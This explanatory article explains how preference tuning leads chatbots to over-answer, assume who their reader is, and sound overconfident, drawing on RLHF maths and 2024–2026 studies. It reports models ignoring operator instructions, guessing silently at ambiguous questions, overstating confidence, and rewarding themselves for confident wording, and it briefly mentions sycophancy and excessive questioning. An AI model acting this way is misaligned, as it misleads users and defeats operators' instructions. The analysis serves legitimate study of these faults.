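# Over-answering and presumed readers: how preference-tuned chatbots assume too much despite their instructions

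## What goes wrong, and how chatbots are trained and instructed

Companies tune chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same message, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. These chatbots often give a full, confident answer when they should ask a question, hold something back or decline. They also often assume who their reader is without being told, and they sometimes do both even when written instructions explicitly tell them not to.

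### An invented example

The following case is invented. A pension scheme puts a chatbot on its website and gives it four standing instructions. It is to answer only about this scheme. Readers may be of any age and in any country, so it should assume nothing about them. If the answer depends on something the user has not said, it should ask one question. No reply may run past three sentences. A user types "When can I take my money out?" and the chatbot replies:

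> You can start taking money from your pension at 55, and from April 2028 that age goes up to 57. As you are approaching retirement, now is the time to plan how you will use it. You can normally take a quarter of your savings tax-free, and you pay income tax on the rest. Your State Pension comes later, and you can check your forecast. If you have pensions from earlier jobs, you could consider combining them. Many people leave part of their savings invested and draw an income from it. Taking everything at once could push you into a higher tax band.

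The reply breaks all four instructions. It discusses the State Pension and pensions from earlier jobs, which lie outside the scheme, and it opens with the general British rule, although the scheme's own rules may set a different age. It assumes the user's age by saying "as you are approaching retirement", and the user's country by mentioning the tax-free quarter and the State Pension. The user could want to take money out to retire, to move savings to another scheme, or to recover contributions after a few months in a job, but the reply doesn't ask which. It is also seven sentences long, when two would have been enough: "That depends on what you have in mind. Are you thinking of retiring, or of leaving the scheme?"

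Over-answering means answering, or answering more fully, when the facts, the request or the instructions call for a question, an abstention, less detail or a refusal. In the example, the chatbot over-answers by failing to ask a question, giving advice about other pensions and adding four unnecessary sentences. The presumed reader is the person a chatbot writes for when neither the instructions nor the conversation has established who the reader is. Here the presumed reader is a British worker near the end of a career, but the actual user might be 26 and about to emigrate.

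Over-answering and presuming a reader often occur together, but either can occur alone. The reply "At 55" is very short, yet it still assumes a British reader. A ten-paragraph survey of the scheme's rules for every age and country would be far too much, even though it presumes no particular reader. Whether a reader counts as presumed also depends on what information the chatbot had. If the scheme had told it that all members are British and over fifty, it would have had some basis for the remark about approaching retirement.

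Three better-known faults are similar to these. Hallucination is stating something false or unsupported, but the pension reply would still be wrong for this user even if every general rule in it were correct. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and the pension user had offered no opinion to flatter. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an April 2025 update, which *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' published rules, gives as an example of a gap between rules and behaviour. Wordiness is a matter of style, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* treat it as one in listing a May 2026 update for fewer overly long responses. The pension reply could be cut by half and still assume a British reader and omit the question the chatbot should have asked.

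### From predicting text to preference tuning

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that had only been pretrained, continued with George W. Bush, then state governors, an executive order and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush and added the dates of his two terms. Lambert calls this reply concise, and it is, though its second sentence adds information that the prompt did not request.

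The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate the responses in example conversations. By the end, the model responds to a question by answering it. Training still teaches the model to predict the next token, but only its errors on the response count, not those on the user's message. By Lambert's figures, the recipe for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that the first ChatGPT drew on, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

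Imitation gives the model one response to copy but no information about which responses are worse. To provide that information, developers collect two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. People made these judgements at first, but now another language model often makes them. Some developers don't judge each pair. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one.

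In the classic form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores responses. They usually make it out of the fine-tuned model itself, with a small added layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

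P is the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B, and r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the judges made.

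Only the difference between two responses' scores matters. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so the scores rank responses but don't show whether any of them is good enough. If both responses wrongly assume the reader is a Briton near retirement, the judge still picks the better one, and the data doesn't record the shared mistake. Each response also gets a single score, which combines a useful explanation of tax with an unfounded guess at the reader's age.

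In the optimisation step, the chatbot writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, maximising its score without restraint tends to produce responses that score well and serve people badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from that of the model it started from. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact form:

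π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

In this formula, x is the prompt, including any standing instructions and the conversation so far, and y is a possible response. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and the starred π is the same probability for the ideal tuned model. r(x,y) is the reward model's score for the response, and exp is the exponential function. β is a positive number that the developers choose, and a large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting model. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible responses gives the probabilities. Lambert derives the result by combining the reward and penalty into a single divergence between the tuned model and the normalised right-hand side, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are equal.

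As an invented example, suppose the starting model responds to the pension question with a clarifying question 60% of the time and a full answer 40% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores the full answer one point higher, which corresponds to judges preferring it in 73% of comparisons. With β at 1, the full answer rises to 64% of replies. With β at 0.2, it rises to 99%, even though the judges' preference is only moderate. If the clarifying question had scored one point higher instead, the full answer would have almost disappeared at the lower β. The mathematics doesn't inherently favour over-answering, so whether preference tuning causes it depends on what judges reward. The starting model also matters, because tuning multiplies existing probabilities. A reply that the starting model almost never gives therefore needs a much higher score than the alternatives to become common.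 These figures describe the optimum, which real training only approximates.

DPO (direct preference optimization) solves the same formula for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's tuned probability to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Developers can therefore train the chatbot directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses, towards the same target, without training a separate reward model.

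Current models also train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. In several recent recipes that Lambert describes, developers first train separate specialist models (more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra), then train one final model to reproduce all their skills. Preference tuning is one of several stages in training such a model, which makes it harder to trace a fault in the finished chatbot back to that stage.

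### System prompts, operators and users

The pension scheme's instructions reach the finished model as text. Software joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence and labels each as coming from the system, the user or the assistant (the chatbot). The model then continues the sequence from the start of the assistant's turn. The system prompt comes first and holds the deployer's standing instructions. It may give the date, set a tone or correct an unwanted habit. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a line from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that requires the model to omit bullet points, headers and the like when a person asks for minimal formatting. Such lines work only because training has taught the model to follow them. A developer can have the software cut off a reply after a set number of tokens, but no comparable setting makes a chatbot ask a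 question when it should.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on the values and behaviour it intends for its models, uses "operators" for the companies and individuals who build on Claude and "users" for the people who write to it in conversation. OpenAI calls an operator a "developer". One person can be both operator and user. In the pension example, the scheme is the operator and the member is the user. The member usually cannot see the system prompt, and operators often do not follow conversations as they happen, so both can easily fail to notice when the chatbot ignores an instruction.

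Both companies publish an intended order of authority for cases where instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, has five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can displace. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own rules and messages, so the pension scheme's system prompt would be at the developer level, above the user. CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

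Anthropic ranks itself first, operators second and users third, but says this is "not a strict hierarchy", since users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove. Operators may still limit a chatbot to their own subject, and Claude should generally follow a restrictive instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it.

Both companies clearly allow operators to give instructions like the pension scheme's four, and the user asked for nothing that contradicts them, so the reply's failure doesn't come from a conflict of authority. The reply would fall short even without a system prompt. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's revised document in which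 a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may draw on priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The pension chatbot had no earlier remark to draw on, and it presented the reader's age as a fact.

These documents describe aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always meet them. *IHEval* (2025) tested language models on nine tasks in which instructions with different levels of authority either agreed or conflicted, and found that mainstream models of the time struggled to recognise which instruction took priority.

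## Answering when the question leaves something out

A request is underspecified when the right answer depends on something the user has not said. "When can I take my money out?" is an example, because a member who is retiring needs a different answer from one who is leaving after six months. Almost every request leaves something out, but most omissions do no harm. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues therefore distinguish minor gaps, which still allow a good answer, from critical ones, which make a good answer difficult (*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, 2024).

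A chatbot can respond to such a request in four ways. It can make an assumption without saying so ("You can take it from 55"). It can state the assumption and answer ("If you are retiring, you can take it from 55"). It can cover several readings, giving one rule for members who retire and another for members who leave. Or it can ask which the user means. The first two responses rest on the same guess, but a user who is leaving the scheme has a chance to notice it only if the chatbot states it.

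### When asking pays

A question takes the user's time, so it is worth asking only if it improves the answer enough to justify that time. Suppose, in an invented example, that 70% of the members who type the pension question are retiring and 30% are leaving. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If the chatbot assumes the member is retiring and answers at once, it scores 0.7 on average. If it asks first, it answers correctly only 95% of the time, because a few users misunderstand the question or reply unclearly. Asking therefore scores 0.95 minus a penalty for the user's time, which is better than answering at once as long as the penalty is below 0.25.

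Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule, which they take from decision theory:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here q is a question the chatbot could ask, y is a possible reply, and P(y) is the probability of that reply. The chatbot's estimate of how likely each reading is before the reply is b, and its estimate after the reply is b_y. V is the expected worth of the best answer under a given estimate. The chatbot should find the question with the highest VoI(q) minus cost, ask it if the result is above zero, and otherwise answer. In the pension example, V(b) is 0.7 and the sum is 0.95, so VoI(q) is 0.25.

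The result depends on how uncertain the missing detail is and how much harm a wrong answer does. If 95% of members were retiring, answering at once would have an expected value of 0.95, and asking would add nothing. If instead a wrong answer did harm of 2, perhaps because a member resigned after relying on it, answering at once would have an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Asking would have an expected value of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so it would still be better even if that penalty were 0.7.

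The chatbot could also give both rules. If both are correct, the reply scores 1 minus a deduction for the extra reading, which is probably small for two short rules. Answering with a stated assumption can score more than 0.7, because the user can correct it. Suppose every member who is leaving notices the mismatch and writes back, with the same deduction c as for answering a question and the same 95% success rate. The chatbot then scores 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.95 − c), which is more than 0.95 − c whatever the value of c, since only 30% of users have to write a second message. Asking is better again when users overlook the assumption or act on it, or when a wrong guess wastes an hour of work.

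People roughly follow this logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" Not knowing the customer's taste made participants more likely to list every drink when the bar had four, and more likely to ask a clarifying question when it had eight. A second experiment used requests such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet. On a 100-point scale, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when the kitchen had two cabinets instead of one. A third cabinet made no further difference, and making the consequences of a mistake worse had a smaller effect.

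### Direct answers as the default

When a question leaves out information they need, chatbots have tended to make wrong assumptions, hedge at length or refuse, according to Herlihy and colleagues. The team used a language model to classify 600 opening queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It marked more than 23% as critically underspecified, including a request for places to park near 72nd Street. That share is a rough estimate because the team had validated the classifier only on synthetic queries.

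GPT-4, then the leading model, answered directly far more often than it did anything else, even when the question left out critical information. Herlihy and colleagues also simulated users who wanted film recommendations. When the chatbot began by asking up to three questions, it recommended nothing in its first reply, but its later recommendations matched the users' wishes better than immediate ones did, most clearly for the vaguest requests. For those requests, direct answers were also the longest kind of reply, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extended lists. However, the simulated users always answered the chatbot's questions, and real users may leave instead. The researchers suspect that preference tuning on single replies causes the tendency to answer directly, but that claim needs separate evidence.

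Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, looked for the same habit in ten models: six from OpenAI, two Claude models and two from the Qwen family. They drew 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had marked 575 of these as ambiguous and rewritten each of those as several specific questions. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses took the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014.

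Su and Cardie had ten models answer questions and, in a separate run, label each question ambiguous or unambiguous. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then checked the answers for refusals and clarifying questions. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and none asked clarifying questions in response to more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages generally made clarifying questions even rarer. Yet in the labelling run, nine of the ten models correctly labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but do not reveal it unless asked.

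### Do the models know?

The labelling results give that conclusion less support than they seem to. These are the figures for six of the ten models, without the Wikipedia passages:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it labelled ambiguous | Clear questions it labelled ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
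| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Qwen2.5-14B used the label almost equally often for ambiguous and clear questions, so its 69.7% is weak evidence that it recognised ambiguity. GPT-4 rarely used the label at all. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it about 24 percentage points more often for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, so they had some knowledge of ambiguity that their answers did not show. GPT-4o labelled 65% of the annotators' rewritten questions ambiguous, although the rewriting was meant to leave only one reading. Some of these labels may be fair, since annotators can miss a reading, but they are a poor guide to when a chatbot should ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so for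 about 5.4% of the clear questions, a slightly higher rate than for the ambiguous ones.

The two runs also set different tasks. In the answering run, Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly, which partly explains the lack of clarifying questions. In the labelling run, the models had to list possible readings, using a prompt that defined ambiguity and mentioned different entities and time periods as possible sources of it. That prompt could have led them to readings they would not have found otherwise. The models were also old, since newer ones had replaced GPT-4.1 and the Claude 3.5 family well before May 2026.

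Newer models still tend to answer before asking for clarification. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave AmbigQA questions to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without saying that any were ambiguous. A simulated user with one particular reading in mind corrected wrong assumptions and answered the models' questions. Both models usually tried to answer in the first turn, and about 31% of their conversations contained neither a wrong assumption nor a needless question.

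That figure makes guessing look worse than it would be in ordinary use, where users mean the common reading more often than the rare one. The researchers built one conversation for each reading of 1,142 questions, 3,649 in all, so a chatbot that always assumed the same reading of a question would be right in 31% of them. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2.

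Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, come closer to testing what a model can do but does not say. They studied models that turn English questions into database queries. "The average rental price per day" can mean the average of each film's daily price, or the average price divided by the average rental period. If one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, the first calculation gives $2.00 and the second $1.50. The team built 204 sets of three requests. In each set, one request left such a choice open, and the other two each specified a different calculation. The team prompted the models to state any important assumption and to supply queries for other readings.

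The models usually did either calculation correctly when the request specified it. In the sets where a model got both right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the open request with both calculations 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Unlike the models Su and Cardie tested, these almost never raised a choice that the wording had already settled, so a general tendency to see ambiguity everywhere cannot explain the result. An instruction to answer directly cannot explain it either, because the prompt asked for the information that the models left out.

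Even so, a model that can do a calculation on request may not notice that a question allows it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings in only one of 22 sets where the readings differed in how they handled ties, such as whether "the ten largest" should include an eleventh item equal to the tenth. The wording of such a request doesn't point to the choice. A model may also not know one of the readings, in which case it has no reason to ask which was meant. *Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?* has a different answer for each film, and *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that one model may know both films and another only one.

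Xu and colleagues also compared answering each possible reading of a request with asking a clarifying question. For the first approach, the model decided whether a request had more than one reading, then worked out an answer to each separately and showed the answers together. In simulated conversations, this took 35 to 41 fewer user messages per 100 requests than asking did. The approach suits their task, where each request had two short answers, better than it would suit a question with twenty possible answers.

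### Research agents that fill the gap themselves

A wrong guess wastes more time when the answer takes longer to produce. Deep research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three of them with a method called UNDERSPEC-DR. To learn what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use one agent for two weeks and reword any query whose report did not satisfy them. In 176 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a place or period, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

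The team then used a language model to strip the same kinds of detail from queries in three research benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. Each agent received the complete query and its stripped versions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every report's coverage, or how well it met the needs expressed in the complete query. Removing all the details lowered average coverage by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark.

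Removing details from the query did not make the citations measurably worse. For GPT-5.4 with search tools, 70.9% of cited documents supported the claims attached to them when the query was complete, and 68.8% did when details were removed, a difference that could be due to chance. One query was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the query left out the operation, an agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A user could check the sources of such a report and find them sound even though the report covered the wrong subject.

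The scoring partly guarantees this fall in coverage, since no agent could know what the researchers had removed. A report on the drug's uses in general may be a reasonable answer to a general question. The scores therefore measure how much the missing words mattered, and the agents' reactions to the gap are better evidence of over-answering. Wen and colleagues sorted those reactions into three categories. "Ask" means that the agent put a question to the user, "Assume" that it stated an assumption and went on, and "Unaware" that it showed no sign of noticing a gap in either its recorded reasoning or its report. For queries stripped of all the details, the rates varied across the three benchmarks as follows:

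| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When a query left out only its scope limits, no agent asked for clarification in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark. The agents' design may explain some of this. The public version of DR Tulu accepts no follow-up messages, so a user could not have answered a clarifying question in the same conversation.

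In three of the four kinds of stripped query, runs lost more coverage when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness of the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because the agents decided when to state them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mostly when the gap was large and passed over gaps that were easy to fill. A fair test would take the same queries and require a stated assumption in a random half of the runs. Coverage also doesn't measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can see at once if the report addresses the wrong question.

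### How much agents differ

Some models often ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same office tasks in a simulated company, with information missing, and a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Across 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

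They took their tasks from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 285 tasks made incomplete by removing details. When Pu and colleagues ran their own tests in the same simulated company, the models ranked in the same order but had much higher ask rates, at 87% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two teams used different selections of tasks, so a model's ask rate means little without the conditions of the test.

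Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models too few. On tasks that required several software tools, access to the simulated user raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 32 percentage points, and the model asked questions in 97% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 points but asked in 73% of trials, with fewer questions in each, so it gained more than twice as much per question. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its trials and gained 21 points.

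On code repair, however, GPT-5.2 benefited from asking often. It asked in 81% of trials, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve, though it started higher, at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which the study did not measure.

When a model asks also matters. In further tests, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing detail themselves at fixed points in the work. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time when the detail arrived a tenth of the way through, 39% when it arrived 70% of the way through, and 40% when it never arrived. The code-repair results don't support the researchers' conclusion that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On those tasks, stating the goal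 nine-tenths of the way through still gave 71% success, against 46% without it. In sessions where models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through, which is late if the goal itself is unclear.

Models do adjust how often they ask questions when their instructions say how available the user is. Pu and colleagues added a line about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt and ran 300 trials with each version. When the line described a user ready to answer, the model asked 266 questions, and the simulated user's help raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points. When it described a busy user whom the model should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions and the gain was 16.7 points.

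## Sounding certain when the model does not know

A chatbot can also over-answer a clear request when it does not know the answer or when nobody could. Suppose a member asks the pension chatbot when the scheme opened, and the model assigns a 55% probability to 1974, 30% to 1975 and the rest to other years. With those same probabilities, it could reply "1974", "Probably 1974, but check with the scheme" or "I don't know". An evaluation therefore needs to measure three things separately: the probability the model assigns to an answer, the confidence its words express and whether it answers at all.

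### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a good forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence for 60 of its answers and gets 45 of those right, which is 75%. It gives 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, and their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. A low error doesn't make the confidence useful. The model got 69 answers right, so it could have given 69% confidence every time and had no calibration error, but the user would not have learned which answers to doubt.

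Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because the model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the model gives it 90%, the average penalty is 0.76. Lowering the probability to 70% cuts the penalty to 0.61, so training pushes the model toward 70%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form and illustrates it with plots of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

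The formula for preference tuning shows how tuning can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a 70% probability and another 30%, and on such questions the more likely answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer one point higher, tuning with β at 0.2 raises its probability to 99.7%. The answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's probability no longer matches its accuracy.

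### Why confident wording scores well

Users hear certainty even in an answer that contains no statement of confidence, so a chatbot that merely drops its hedges will sound sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

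The team also scored such phrases with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain phrases averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged means that the plain version would be preferred in 99.7% of comparisons. These scores are for phrases such as "I think it's", so the gap between full replies could be smaller.

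The preference datasets behind that reward model show a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the judges disliked hedging but did not favour emphasis. The dislike of hedging is hard to interpret, because a hedged reply may also be vaguer or less accurate than the alternative.

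Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided that difficulty by comparing copies of the same response that differed only in stated confidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line stating a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of each and 0 to 3 to the other. A system prompt explained the scale. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether judges had originally preferred or rejected the response. When the researchers added low confidence to the better response in each pair and high confidence to the worse one, the models became much poorer at picking the better one.

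A reward model with this bias could teach a chatbot to overstate its confidence. Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of small open models to rate, from 0 to 10, their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. The versions that had only supervised fine-tuning used a range of ratings, while the preference-tuned versions mostly gave high ones.

Leng and colleagues also report that ordinary tuning with reinforcement learning worsened calibration, but their figures are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, tuning lowered its calibration error on four of six datasets. On the common-sense questions, its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and its calibration error fell from 20.8 to 17.3 points. The model was still overconfident, but more of its confident answers were right. Mistral 7B's calibration error rose slightly on most datasets.

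Another of their training runs provides clearer evidence. Ordinary preference data rarely includes confidence figures, so the researchers asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, and the unmodified reward model scored it along with the answer. The resulting Llama model got 10.5% of school mathematics problems right when it answered directly, with a calibration error of 89.5 points. On an object-counting test, it got 50.3% right, with an error of 49.7 points. In both cases the two figures add up to 100, as they would if the model claimed complete confidence in every answer. Training with a reward model that scored the confidence figure seems to have pushed that figure to the maximum, regardless of the model's accuracy.

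Overconfidence can also have lasting effects on users. In a 50-round quiz game with feedback, Zhou and colleagues had an AI give five confident wrong answers within the first 20 rounds. Later, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy, players chose correctly whether to rely on it 86% of the time, compared with 98% when it had instead hedged five right answers.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for confident errors that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in wording. Some errors start in pretraining, because many facts follow no pattern a model could learn. The researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. A later stage of training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it.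 Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives at most partial credit.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60. The model that guesses scores about 72, but it also gives users about 28 wrong answers. Under this scoring, guessing can never lower the expected score.

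Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t in its instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t. Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 0.75, the guessing model scores 72 − 28 × 3 = −12, while the one that sometimes answers "I don't know" still scores 60.

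The rule works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model whose confidence tuning raised from 70% to 99.7% would answer even with a threshold of 0.9. It would gain 1 point on the 70% of questions it got right and lose 9 points on each of the others, for an average of −2 per question. Better scoring would therefore need to influence training as well as the final test.

The paper proves that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't include an experiment showing that models guess less when developers change the scoring. Its explanation also doesn't rule out biased reward models as another cause, since a developer can tune a chatbot on human preferences and then choose the version that scores best on benchmarks.

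### How often models decline to answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that models should decline to answer, including questions with unknown answers, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training targets. This may be because reasoning training rewards only a correct final answer, so "I don't know" scores nothing, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

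Models often answer unanswerable questions even though their internal states contain evidence that the questions can't be answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet fail to say when a problem is unsolvable. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures a similar gap. For each question, the researchers computed a number from the model's internal state after it read the question but before it wrote anything. The number's sign, positive or negative, correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

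The number tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the internal state held some information about them. But an average of 27% of unanswerable questions still fell on the "answer" side, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. Moving the dividing line would put more of these on the "decline" side, but the model would also decline more questions that it could answer. The models had a useful but imperfect signal, which doesn't show that they knew each question was unanswerable.

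False certainty is riskier in agents, which can do harm before they report a problem. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent passed a pair only if it acted on the sound task and held back on the altered one, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. For tasks that changed something in the environment, the researchers checked the agent's actions as well as its final message.

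| Model | Acted on the sound task | Held back on the altered task | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

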